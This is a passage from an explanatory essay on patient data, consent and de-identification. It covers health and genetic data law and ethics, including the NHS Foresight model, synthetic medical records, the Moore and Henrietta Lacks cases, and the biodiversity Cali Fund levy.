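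In one of the Board's examples, several university hospitals pool patient records under a single broad consent, which covers a list of medical disciplines but isn't limited to particular diseases. An ethics committee reviews each project, patients can sign up for news of new projects, and after five years the hospitals must ask for consent again before adding new records. The woman's form mentions only "future medical research", with no list of disciplines or time limit, so it would probably fall short.

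The Board also has a test for what counts as research, and it applies this to AI companies too. It considers six factors:

- a systematic method;
- ethical standards;
- results that others can check;
- independent and qualified researchers;
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute something new.

If a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, passes an ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper, its work counts as research even though it may use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers to improve its marketing does not count as research.

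If a project passes the test, the GDPR presumes that reusing data for it is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. In the Board's example, an institute collects public social media posts to study a dialect, then uses them in a second research project to develop a spelling app. The institute doesn't need to assess whether the two purposes are compatible, although it still needs a legal basis for using the data. But an institution that collected data for research and wants to use it for something else has to make that assessment.

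Consent is only one possible legal basis. The EDPB says that if a new project goes beyond what people agreed to, the institution must ask them again or find another basis. For health data, it also needs either explicit consent or a law that permits the use. A patient's consent form therefore doesn't necessarily settle what the hospital can do with her data. If the hospital relied on public interest from the start, it never promised her that it would use the data only for oncology.

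### Foresight and the limits of a Covid-only promise

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, including diagnoses, hospital admissions and medications.

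The researchers did not ask these people for consent. Officials had collected some of the data from general practitioners (GPs) during the pandemic, on the understanding that researchers would use it only for Covid. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by a Foresight researcher, states that the data was available "for COVID-19 related research only". Patients were therefore relying on a stated purpose and an oversight system to enforce it, much like people who give broad consent, but nobody had given them the chance to refuse.

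The launch publicity described a more general tool. In *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre said the model could transform patient care by finding opportunities for early treatment. On 4 June 2025, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2025) raised concerns that the project had used data intended for Covid research to train an AI. A joint committee of GPs called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, the College and the British Medical Association said they had not known about the project. NHS England agreed to pause it.

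Foresight went through an approval process. In *NHS: Databases*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Merron (2025) said the project came under an existing data-sharing agreement for research on Covid and heart disease. An independent advisory group had reviewed that agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. Each project then needed approval from a board that included an NHS representative. But work on Foresight only began in 2023, according to a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential (2025). If that is right, all eight reviews took place before the project began. medConfidential also says that the public register of data uses did not describe the project.

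Supporters can argue that Foresight was Covid research. The pandemic affected almost every part of the health service, and a model needs complete medical histories to predict its indirect effects, such as heart attacks after missed appointments. NHS England also points out that data on the whole population lets researchers study rare diseases and minority groups that smaller datasets often miss. But its own page lists a plan to "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research". An official can limit the questions researchers ask a model, but a model trained on 40,000 types of event will learn about far more than Covid. The promise to patients is meaningless unless the limit applies to the model as well as the data.

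The project partly addressed this. According to the slides, the model and its predictions stay inside NHS England's secure system, under the same data-sharing agreement as the records. The companies that supplied the computing power had no access to either. This is one practical way for duties to follow data into what is made from it, without anyone having to settle whether the model contains personal information, but it works only as long as the agreement holds.

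Foresight was still on hold this autumn. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account, quotes a paper the researchers released in August 2026. The researchers had already trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, when they lost access, and the pause did not undo that training. They had not asked to take any results out of the secure system.

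The group also says that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that this was a Covid project. The ICO withheld some of its correspondence on the matter when someone requested it, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests.

medConfidential adds that a new government direction in 2026 authorised wider use of the GP data. If officials can widen the purpose after collecting the records, a patient who trusts the system has to trust its future rules too. Hansson and colleagues anticipated this problem when they required an ethics board to approve any change in a biobank's authority.

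### When the generator's output goes on sale

If the hospital builds its generator so that other researchers can test their methods, the purpose is close to the "future medical research" that the woman agreed to. The technique might surprise her, but the Board allows research to develop in unexpected directions within the agreed field.

A commercial partner doesn't automatically change this. Drug companies sell the treatments they test, and most people who join a trial know it. If the company that buys the synthetic records runs a proper study of rare diseases and publishes the results, its work may count as research. But in this example the company uses the records to build a product, and if the hospital attaches no conditions to the sale, the next buyer could be an insurer. The hospital can't check future uses against the woman's expectations without knowing what they will be, so her consent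 to research doesn't cover an unrestricted sale.

The hospital might reply that it needs her consent only for the training, because if the synthetic records really are anonymous, what buyers do with them is no longer a use of her data. That may be correct under data protection law, but the hospital fed her chart into the generator to make something to sell, and it would have to justify that purpose even if no buyer ever learned anything about her.

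The hospital also couldn't claim that the use was impossible to foresee. Broad consent makes sense when nobody knows what research will come next. A hospital that already intends to sell synthetic records can tell new patients about the generator, the sale and any uses it will forbid. Many would probably still agree. Before training, it could write once to patients like the woman, who signed before the plan existed. That would take 10,000 letters, while specific consent would require 200,000 a year. Some patients will have moved or died, and the hospital would have to leave out their charts or find another justification for including them.

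## Does removing names end the duties owed to a person?

The hospital could avoid sending those letters by taking the names off the charts. In the United States, that step often ends researchers' legal duties to patients under both the Common Rule and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) privacy rule, which applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors.

### When a patient stops being a human subject

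The Common Rule protects "human subjects". When researchers reuse existing records, a patient is a human subject only if she is alive and a researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about her. HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance on coded data that information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

The same chart can therefore fall under the rule for one researcher and not for another. Suppose the hospital sends the woman's coded chart to a university but keeps the list of codes. If both sides agree that the hospital won't release the list while the patients are alive, the university's researchers are not doing human subjects research. They don't need her consent, and neither their work nor the agreement needs an ethics board's approval. If they later work out who she is, the rule applies to them.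 The rule also covers a researcher who drew her blood for a study, even if he removes her name before analysing the sample, because he dealt with her directly.

*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017), which sets out the current version, explains the reasoning behind this. Research on existing records carries no physical risk, so the harm would come mainly from someone disclosing private information. If nobody can tell whose information it is, that harm seems to disappear.

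HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. Under expert determination, a specialist in statistical methods determines and documents that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even using other reasonably available information. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, exact dates and most of the postal code. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a very small risk of identification. Once a hospital has used either one, HIPAA puts no limits on who receives the data or what they do with it.

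The 18 identifiers that Safe Harbor requires removing don't include diagnoses or ages below 90. Suppose the woman's disease affects one person in 100,000 and she lives in a state of 6 million people. About 60 people there have it, about 30 of them women. If their ages are spread over 80 years, there is on average less than one woman of each age, so she is probably the only one her age. A colleague who knows her age and diagnosis could find her row and read her blood results and treatments. An expert might notice this, but someone who only removes the 18 identifiers could easily miss it.

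### Why the US dropped a plan to require consent

In September 2015, sixteen federal departments and agencies proposed to bring all research on biospecimens, such as blood and tissue, under the Common Rule, whether or not anyone could identify the donor. Researchers would have needed consent in almost every case, although broad consent would have been enough. Ethics boards could rarely have waived the requirement. The agencies argued that most people wanted to be asked, and that ignoring this wish put publicly funded research in an "increasingly untenable position".

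They received more than 2,100 comments. Almost half of the commenters discussed this proposal, and 80% of that group opposed it. Some opponents had desmoid tumours, which are rare and can cause people to lose a limb. Research on these tumours depends on a small number of stored tissue blocks, and the patients feared that researchers would lose access to them.

Many opponents feared that hospitals would stop collecting samples because asking patients and tracking the answers would cost too much, not that patients would refuse. Smaller and rural hospitals would probably drop out first, leaving researchers with samples from a narrower range of people. An employee of California's health department gave the example of blood spots taken from newborns. Only 52% of new parents had the chance to consent to research, and 90% of those agreed. Researchers could therefore use about 47% of the samples,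 even though only about 5% of parents had said no.

Opponents also pointed out that a laboratory can't honour someone's consent without knowing which sample is theirs, so the proposal would have kept donors linked to samples that might otherwise have been de-identified. A group of pathologists asked why a tissue sample should need consent when a de-identified medical record doesn't, since either could be traced back to the patient.

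Most of the proposal's support came from members of the public who wanted researchers to ask for their consent every time, without exception. Some distrusted medical research, and others wanted to receive results or a share of any profits. But a strong majority of this group disliked broad consent and didn't want ethics boards to be able to waive consent. The proposal relied on both, so it wouldn't have given them what they wanted.

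The agencies dropped the proposal in January 2017, saying the comments had cast doubt on their belief that most people wanted the change. The comments were weak evidence of public opinion, since people who comment on federal regulations are not a representative sample. They are better evidence about cost, because many came from people who would have had to run the system.

The final rule did add some transparency. Where it applies, a consent form must tell people that researchers may remove their identifying details and reuse their information or samples. The agencies must also re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and consider listing technologies that produce identifiable information. They expected whole genome sequencing to be among the first candidates. Even if they list it, a stored blood sample will not count as identifiable until a researcher sequences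 it.

### Finding the patient again

One objection to the American approach is that de-identification often fails. Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that data can't be both useful and perfectly anonymous, because the details that make a record useful also help someone match it to other sources. Luc Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. They also showed how to calculate the chance that a match is right, and found that it is often high even when the sample is small. This weakens data holders' common argument that an apparent match in a small sample could easily be somebody else.

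Opponents of the 2015 proposal cited a much lower figure, from a study that put the risk of re-identification after an intrusion into a database at 0.22%. Rocher's estimate instead measures how distinctive people are to someone who already knows all 15 attributes, which most intruders don't. But an average risk is a poor guide to the risk for an unusual patient. At 0.22%, about 22 of the hospital's 10,000 patients would be identifiable, and the woman with the rare disease is more likely than most to be one of them.

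Machine learning has since made some records identifiable in new ways. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes a researcher in New Zealand who removed identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared them with researchers worldwide. A later project using these and other images showed that individual X-rays could be linked to one another, so anyone with a named X-ray of a patient might be able to find that patient's images in the "anonymous" set. The hosting platforms were then asked to remove the images, but removal doesn't affect copies already downloaded. WHO adds that de-identification may be impossible for voice recordings and genomes. A genome can be traced to a person through relatives whose identity and partial sequence are known.

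The University of Washington responded to this risk in August 2025 by changing how it interprets "human subject". Its ethics board now reviews some of the medical school's AI research on de-identified patient data that would previously have been exempt. The board can still waive the requirement for patients' consent in low-risk studies of existing data.

That may be a reasonable response, since a patient who agrees to a study is as easy to identify in the data as one who was never asked. Secure systems, contracts and penalties for re-identification reduce that risk more directly. Many commenters on the 2015 proposal preferred penalties, and the agencies pointed out that a researcher who re-identifies samples without approval already breaks the Common Rule. But that rule doesn't apply to data brokers or hackers.

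Under the re-identification objection, too, duties end when nobody can identify the patient, and the only dispute is over how often that happens. Someone who believes duties continue even then needs a different argument.

### The Havasupai blood samples

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with high rates of diabetes. Members understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003 at a student's presentation at the university.

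Members objected to the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding because both subjects carry stigma. The migration research suggested that their ancestors had come from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon. In 2010 the university settled the tribe's lawsuit, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood.

None of these complaints depended on anyone learning whose blood was in which tube, so the members would have had the same reasons to object if the university had coded every sample before starting the additional studies. Under the Common Rule, researchers elsewhere who received only coded samples, with no access to the key, could do the same studies today without asking anyone.

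Still, the case doesn't show that every unexpected use of anonymous data wrongs the people it came from. The researchers had dealt with the donors in person and left them with a particular understanding of the project. Published papers named the tribe, so the members were identifiable as a group even if no individual was. Because the case settled, no court decided whether donors have a right to control how researchers use their samples.

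Even if the donors had consented, a finding about schizophrenia in a small tribe would still affect members who never gave blood. Protections for individual records don't address this kind of harm. A few commenters on the 2015 proposal said the same of every definition of "identifiable" under discussion. WHO notes that research on Indigenous health data may need ethics review to ensure that the community's own rules on data apply, whatever the data were originally collected for.

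The hospital's 10,000 patients aren't a community in this sense and have no council to speak for them. The Havasupai case applies to them only in the gap between what people were told and what researchers did. If the woman agreed to medical research and the hospital gives her coded chart to an insurer, it has misled her even if the insurer can't identify her. If another research team uses the chart to study a related disease, it is much harder to say what she has lost.

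An advisory committee to the US health department proposed a way to act on this distinction in its comments on the 2015 plan. People could opt out of research on material left over from their care, and reviewers would check whether a proposed use of identified samples was likely to be objectionable. The committee also wanted stricter protection against "dignity harms". These measures would have targeted the studies people are most likely to mind, but hospitals would still have had to track everyone who opted out.

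### Waiving ethics review for synthetic data

Synthetic records go further than de-identified ones, because no record belongs to a real patient. In September 2025, *Nature* reported in *AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say* that several medical centres had waived their normal ethics review for research on such data. They included Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis, the Ottawa Hospital, the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario and the Humanitas Research Hospital in Milan. The centres reasoned that the data contained no real or traceable patient information.

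A Washington University researcher similarly told Healthcare Innovation that data derived by computer "no longer constitute human subjects data". Washington University School of Medicine says the university also wants to speed up research that could save lives. The researcher's explanation is a sound reading of the Common Rule for researchers who only download synthetic rows, as long as they can't trace any row to a patient.

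Whether that condition holds depends on the dataset. In their tests, Yao and colleagues found synthetic data that passed a common privacy check but left about one person in twenty badly exposed. The Common Rule also covers researchers who "generate" identifiable information, so a generator that produces a near-copy of the woman's chart could bring the work back under the rule. An institution that waives review for all synthetic data assumes this won't happen.

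The waiver also doesn't settle which rules apply when staff train the generator on real charts. If the charts have names on them and the project counts as research, the Common Rule applies, and the staff need consent, a waiver or an exemption. The rule doesn't apply if they have only coded charts and no access to the key. If the hospital is only building a product to sell, the project may not count as research, because the rule covers work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. WHO reports different views on whether patients should have to consent to the training. Some think the output is anonymous enough to make consent unnecessary, while others point out that the generator may have learned from identifiable records.

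Dividing a project between two organisations can leave nobody responsible for reviewing it. WHO cites a study in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. Cornell University's ethics board didn't review the study because Facebook had already run the experiment and the Cornell researcher was only analysing existing data. Facebook said it had conducted an internal review. The same gap could arise if a company trains a synthetic data generator outside the research rules and a university then analyses output that it regards as anonymous.

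WHO says researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy, "not as a means of escaping oversight". Ethics boards also consider whether a study is scientifically sound, and synthetic data can make a study unsound. A generator may invent links between characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, that don't exist in the real patients. WHO describes these false links as partly unavoidable, because a dataset that reproduced every real combination would copy the original too closely. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that synthetic data can give people unwarranted confidence in medical AI. The UK Statistics Authority recommends that anyone who shares a synthetic dataset label it clearly and state its intended use, fidelity and limitations.

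Reviewing the generator once, before anyone uses its output, would make more sense than having an ethics board review every study. WHO doubts that boards can always judge whether a dataset is at risk of re-identification, and suggests that data access committees or new specialised bodies could take on some of the boards' work. Reviewers could check which charts went into the generator, what the patients had been told, how exposed the most unusual patients are, and who will be allowed to have the records. Researchers could then use approved datasets without further review, which would keep most of the speed that Washington University wants.

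### Does synthetic data circumvent consent?

Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data lets companies avoid the consent rules that give people some control over AI. The Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete models have mostly depended on showing deception, which is harder when nobody can trace whose data a model was derived from or what those people agreed to.

Whitney and Norman take their example from a test of facial recognition that one of them had worked on. The test was meant to check companies' accuracy claims, because police and courts rely on these systems. It used CASIA-WebFace, a set of celebrity photographs collected from the web, along with copies degraded to imitate surveillance footage. Nobody had asked the celebrities for informed consent. A second dataset came from commercial software that generates faces. Such software often starts from scans of real people, whose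 consent Whitney and Norman describe as ambiguous at best. The software used for the test also produced mostly white faces when set to randomise race, and had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

The argument that duties continue is strongest where the data was collected improperly. If a company takes photographs without permission, generates new faces from them and deletes the originals, the people in the photographs still have a complaint about what the company did. Training on someone's photographs can also make that person easier to recognise. Whitney and Norman cite research showing that facial recognition works better on people whose faces were in its training data.

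But a company circumvents consent only if it needed someone's consent. If people agreed to have their scans used to make synthetic faces, the company hasn't bypassed their consent, however many faces it generates. Nor does it bypass anyone's consent if its designers create data from rules without using anyone's records. Whitney and Norman accept part of this, since they support synthetic data made from sources that properly consented, and would like communities to create synthetic data about themselves.

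Whitney and Norman also want consent to protect people whose data a company never used. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, ran a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers, including people in legally protected groups, as likely criminals. It had trained the system on footage from its shops without the customers' consent. They point out that if Rite Aid had used synthetic faces, the Federal Trade Commission could not have relied on deceptive data collection and would have had to show that using the system was unfair. That would make enforcement harder, but the commission did bring its case on grounds of unfairness, which fits the harm better. As with Amazon's hiring algorithm, the people the system misjudges have the same complaint whatever data the company trained it on.

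## Who has a claim on products made from people's samples and genomes?

Biologists were making products from patients' samples long before anyone trained generative models on patients' medical records. A laboratory can grow a patient's tissue into a cell line that keeps dividing after the patient dies, or use blood samples to find a gene and patent a test for it. People whose samples went into such products have asked for control over them, disclosure of the researchers' plans, a share of the money, or a seat on the body that decides who may use them. Courts have refused them control, but each of the other three claims has succeeded somewhere, for different reasons.

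### John Moore's cells

In 1976 John Moore went to the University of California's medical centre in Los Angeles with a rare leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, a normal treatment. Moore later alleged that Golde had already arranged, without telling him, to keep part of it for research. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle for check-ups at which Golde took more samples, including blood and bone marrow. Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, the university patented it in 1984, and a biotechnology company gave Golde shares and a consulting contract.

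Moore sued for conversion, or interference with someone else's property. If the cells were still his, he could sue anyone who had them, including companies that had never dealt with him. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California rejected this claim. It found no earlier case in which a patient had kept ownership of tissue after an operation, and state law already limited what anyone could do with such tissue. The court also held that the cell line was distinct from the cells, and that researchers could patent it because they had produced it through their own inventive work. GEN (2006), a biotechnology trade publication, summarizes the court's reasoning as being that Moore didn't own the cells once they had left his body, so he couldn't own the line or the patent either.

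The judges also worried that allowing conversion claims over cells would discourage laboratories from sharing them. Conversion doesn't require fault, so a scientist who received cells in good faith could be liable because a doctor had failed to get proper consent years before. The court thought any extension of conversion to cells should come from the legislature.

The Supreme Court of California did let Moore sue Golde over what Golde hadn't told him. A doctor who has a research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment must disclose it before the patient agrees to treatment. The court also gave Moore a chance to rewrite this claim against the university and the companies, but it ended the property claim against all of them. It was only deciding whether Moore's allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so it didn't decide whether Golde had misled him.

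Stanley Mosk, one of the dissenting judges, thought the surviving claim was worth very little. To win, a patient had to show that a reasonable person who knew about the doctor's interest would have refused the treatment, and few people with leukaemia would refuse an operation they needed. The claim also gave Moore no share of the profits and was hard to use against anyone except his own doctor. Mosk was right about the limits of the remedy. The majority's concern about innocent researchers explains why a stranger who received the cells shouldn't be liable, but it is a poor reason to let Golde keep his gains if he knew that Moore hadn't agreed.

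### The families who helped to find a gene

Canavan disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder most common in Ashkenazi Jewish families. From the late 1980s, affected families gave the researcher Reuben Matalon blood and tissue, including samples from children who had died. They also raised money, recruited other families and helped build a registry. Matalon found the gene in 1993. The hospital he worked for patented it and began to charge for tests and restrict who could offer them. According to Horty Springer's summary of the case, the families had expected the results to stay in the public domain so that testing would be affordable and other scientists could look for a cure.

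In *Greenberg vs. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc* (2003), a federal judge in Florida, Federico Moreno, dismissed nearly all of the families' claims. On property he followed Moore, and added that the families had donated the samples without expecting them back. He also rejected the informed consent claim, which had survived in Moore's case. Matalon was doing research on the samples rather than treating the families, and Moreno didn't think a researcher's duty to get informed consent extended to disclosing his financial plans. He thought such a duty would force researchers to keep checking whether new developments required disclosure, and would let donors control the research long after they had handed over their samples.

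He allowed only the claim for unjust enrichment, which applies when someone knowingly accepts a benefit from another person in circumstances that make it unfair to keep it without paying. The claim doesn't require ownership, so the families could bring it even though the tissue was no longer theirs. The judge relied on the fact that they had put time and money, as well as tissue, into a continuing collaboration.

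Greenfield (2006) saw the ruling in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* as a precedent for challenging the commercial use and patenting of human genetic material. It is a fairly weak precedent, because the judge decided only that the claim could proceed, and the two sides settled later in 2003. The settlement let the hospital keep collecting royalties on tests but allowed scientists to use the gene free of charge in the search for a cure. The ruling would also do little to help someone who only gave blood, because the judge relied heavily on the other things the families had done.

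### Henrietta Lacks's genome and the profits from her cells

In 1951 Henrietta Lacks, a 30-year-old Black woman, went to a Baltimore hospital with cervical cancer. She died later that year. Without her knowledge or consent, doctors used a sample of her tumour to grow the HeLa cell line. It was the first human cell line that could reproduce indefinitely, and laboratories around the world still use it. Her family has since made two claims, one about information and the other about money.

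The first began in March 2013, when scientists at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the genome of a HeLa line without asking the family. No rule required them to ask. The Common Rule's definition of a human subject covers only living people, as does the GDPR's definition of personal data. But Lacks's children each inherited half of her genome, and her grandchildren about a quarter, so the sequence could suggest their risks of inherited conditions. The scientists took the genome offline after the family objected.

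A second team, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was about to publish another HeLa genome. NIH officials met the Lacks family several times and announced an agreement in August 2013. Scientists who want the full sequence must apply to the NIH, and a committee that includes family members reviews their applications. Scientists must also acknowledge the family when they publish. The agreement gave the family no money.

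The family therefore got a role in governance without proving that it owned anything or that anyone had broken the law. That role is limited, because the NIH can require only the researchers it funds to deposit their HeLa sequences in its database. A researcher with other funding can buy the cells and sequence them again.

The second claim was about profits. In 2021 Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier that sells HeLa products, for unjust enrichment. Seeger Weiss, a law firm that has acted for the estate, stresses in *Henrietta Lacks* that the company kept selling them long after the cells' origins became widely known. The case settled in August 2023, according to KFF Health News' *Henrietta Lacks family settles over research use of her cancer cells*. Novartis settled with the estate in February 2026, on terms that PBS News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta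 Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026) says aren't public. Viatris had also settled by mid-March, when Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reported that a similar suit against Ultragenyx was continuing.

Three companies have now settled rather than go to trial, but confidential settlements don't show what a court would decide. The estate's argument still matters because it targets companies that had no part in taking the cells, which the California court had refused to let Moore do through property law. The argument depends on nobody having asked Lacks for permission and on the sellers having known that, and most contributors couldn't prove both about a product.

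### When a community makes the claim

Moore, the Canavan families and the Lacks estate all went to court after the product existed, but Indigenous groups have tried to settle who has a claim before researchers take a sample. In the 1980s a researcher in British Columbia collected blood from more than 800 members of the Nuu-chah-nulth, a group of First Nations on Vancouver Island, for an arthritis study. He later moved abroad with the blood and used it to study ancestry, much as researchers did with the Havasupai samples.

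Laura Arbour and Doris Cook proposed in *DNA on Loan* (2006) that researchers should only borrow samples, with the participant or community keeping its rights in them. A researcher who wanted to do a different study would have to ask again. Canada's main funder of health research adopted the idea in its 2007 guidelines on research with Aboriginal people, which treated samples as on loan unless the research agreement said otherwise.

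This reverses the starting point in Moore, where tissue stopped being the patient's once it left his body. It does so by agreement, without needing a court to recognise property in tissue. It works best for things a researcher can give back. A laboratory can return a tube of blood, but if it has already sequenced the DNA, it still has the data. A community that cares about later products has to write them into the agreement.

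The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, extend the idea from samples to data. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should benefit from data about its people, lands and culture, and should have authority over how others use that data. People who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later reuse. The Alliance meant CARE to complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR principle even if the people it describes have no say in who reuses it.

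CARE is not law, so it binds only institutions that adopt it. It also gives the claim to a group, which raises the question of who speaks for it. A community's leaders could refuse to let a member's data be used for research into her own illness, even if she wants it used. Individual consent has the opposite problem, because one person who agrees to share her data can reveal something about the rest of the group.

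A community can contribute to a product that identifies no one, as a dispute over a gene chip shows. A gene chip tests a person's DNA at chosen positions where people are known to differ. Most early chips relied heavily on DNA from people of European descent, so they missed many variants common in Africa. The Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain worked with Thermo Fisher on a chip that would capture these variants better, using data from samples that African universities and research institutes had sent it. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa accused Sanger of commercialising this work without a proper agreement or the participants' consent, and asked for its samples back. Sanger denied misusing them.

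Such a chip's design is a list of positions in the genome. Removing any one participant would barely change the list, and nobody could identify that participant from it, but without the participants as a group the chip wouldn't exist. The dispute was therefore about contribution alone. A better chip would help researchers study diseases in African populations, which is a good reason for Sanger's project and perhaps for selling the chip cheaply in Africa. It doesn't settle whether the partners who supplied the samples should have had a say in the terms.

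Stellenbosch made the demand, not the participants. The university had sent the samples, so it was the party with an agreement to enforce. International law on the genes of plants, animals and microbes goes further by giving the claim to governments.

### A levy on genetic sequences

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty from 1992, recognises each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources. A company that wants to collect a plant in Brazil may need the government's permission and an agreement to share any profits. The treaty's member states have excluded human genetic material from these rules, so they don't apply to cases like Moore's. The rules are still the largest attempt so far to extend a duty to share benefits from biological material to data derived from it.

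Sequencing created a gap in the rules. Once someone has uploaded a plant's genome to a public database, a company can use it to develop a drug without handling the plant or asking anyone's permission. Diplomats call such data digital sequence information. Tracing a product back to particular sequences would be very difficult, because a company may compare thousands of them to develop it, and each may have contributed almost nothing on its own.

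In 2024 the Convention on Biological Diversity's member states agreed on the Cali Fund as a way round this. Large companies in listed sectors that use sequence data, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to such data, should pay in 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $2 billion would pay $20 million on the first basis or $10 million on the second. It wouldn't need to work out which country's sequences it had used. Some proposals to pay people for AI training data use a similar levy.

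Payment into the fund is voluntary. When it opened in February 2025, its designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). One of them, TierraViva AI, gave $1,000. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't.

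The drug industry also objects to the design. Its international federation, IFPMA, says the scheme overlaps with existing laws and misunderstands how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. In an August statement, IFPMA (2026) asked for assurance that paying into the fund would also satisfy national obligations. Companies have a reasonable complaint if they could pay the fund and then be charged again by the country where the plant grew. But governments don't want to give up that second payment. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks, negotiators added the words "without prejudice to national legislation" after India raised concerns in 2024 about sovereignty over sequence data.

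The treaty's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A letter from the COP17 Presidency, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, listed their remaining disagreements three days before the meeting ended. One was whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequence data. The second option seems fairer to a firm that rarely uses such data, but it would bring back the tracing problem that the levy avoids.

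The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, postponed that question. It kept the two rates as indicative figures, set up a working group to report to the next conference, and supported temporary annual certificates for companies that pay. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts and that the next conference will be in Quito in 2028.

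The draft also invited views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data. The answer could decide whether an AI company has to pay. A biotechnology firm might train a model on millions of natural sequences and then sell artificial ones that match nothing in any database. If only direct use of a natural sequence counts, the firm could argue that it owes nothing. If training also counts, it owes the same as a company that works from the natural sequences themselves. The patients in the hospital example face the same question about synthetic records.

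Under the draft, the fund can't pay anything out before the next conference unless it has collected $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had in October. Half of any payout would go to developing countries and countries in transition, mostly according to a biodiversity index, and the other half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Communities could receive money directly or through their governments. Neither half depends on whose sequences companies used, so no individual or village could claim a share on the grounds that a product came from a plant on its land.

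Some campaigners want a say over the data as well as a share of the money. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, said in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), published by Forest & Finance, that provider countries, Indigenous peoples and local communities need "a real voice" in how others generate, access and use the data. The alliance also called for fair benefit-sharing, but relying on money alone is risky because the fund is nearly empty. A community that helps to decide who gets access has some influence even if nobody ever makes a profit.

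### What the hospital's patients could claim

The woman with the rare disease would probably lose if she claimed to own the hospital's synthetic records. Moore lost his ownership claim even though the cell line came directly from his cells, and the link between a synthetic record and her chart is less direct.

A claim about disclosure would depend on her doctor's role. If her own doctor had a stake in the generator and ordered extra blood tests to improve it, she would be in much the same position as Moore. If the hospital's data team used existing charts, the duty in Moore's case doesn't fit well, because it concerns interests that could affect a doctor's advice about treatment.

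Her claim to money would be weaker than the Canavan families', since she contributed to the generator only by being treated. A patients' association that had recruited members and paid to collect their records would have a better case. She could use the Lacks estate's argument only if the hospital had used her chart without permission, and she could use it against the company that bought the records only if the company knew that.

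A seat on a governance committee is the one claim that doesn't require her to prove ownership, wrongdoing or a measurable contribution, but the hospital would have to be willing to offer it. It could also give her more control than it gives the Lacks family, because anyone can buy HeLa cells and sequence them again, whereas the charts exist only in the hospital's system. A committee that included patients could decide whether to build the generator and who may buy its output. Once the hospital has sold the records without conditions, though, the committee would have as little control over them as the NIH has over HeLa cells in other people's labs.

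## How does the law treat information derived from personal data?

John Moore lost his property claim because he couldn't show that he owned the cell line. Data protection rights don't depend on ownership. Under the GDPR, a person has rights over information that relates to her, even if a company worked it out with its own software and at its own expense. Suppose the woman's doctor buys the diagnostic tool, and it estimates that the woman has a 60% chance of developing heart disease. She didn't supply that figure, but it is about her, so she has some rights over it, though weaker ones than she has over her original blood results.

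### Content, purpose and effect

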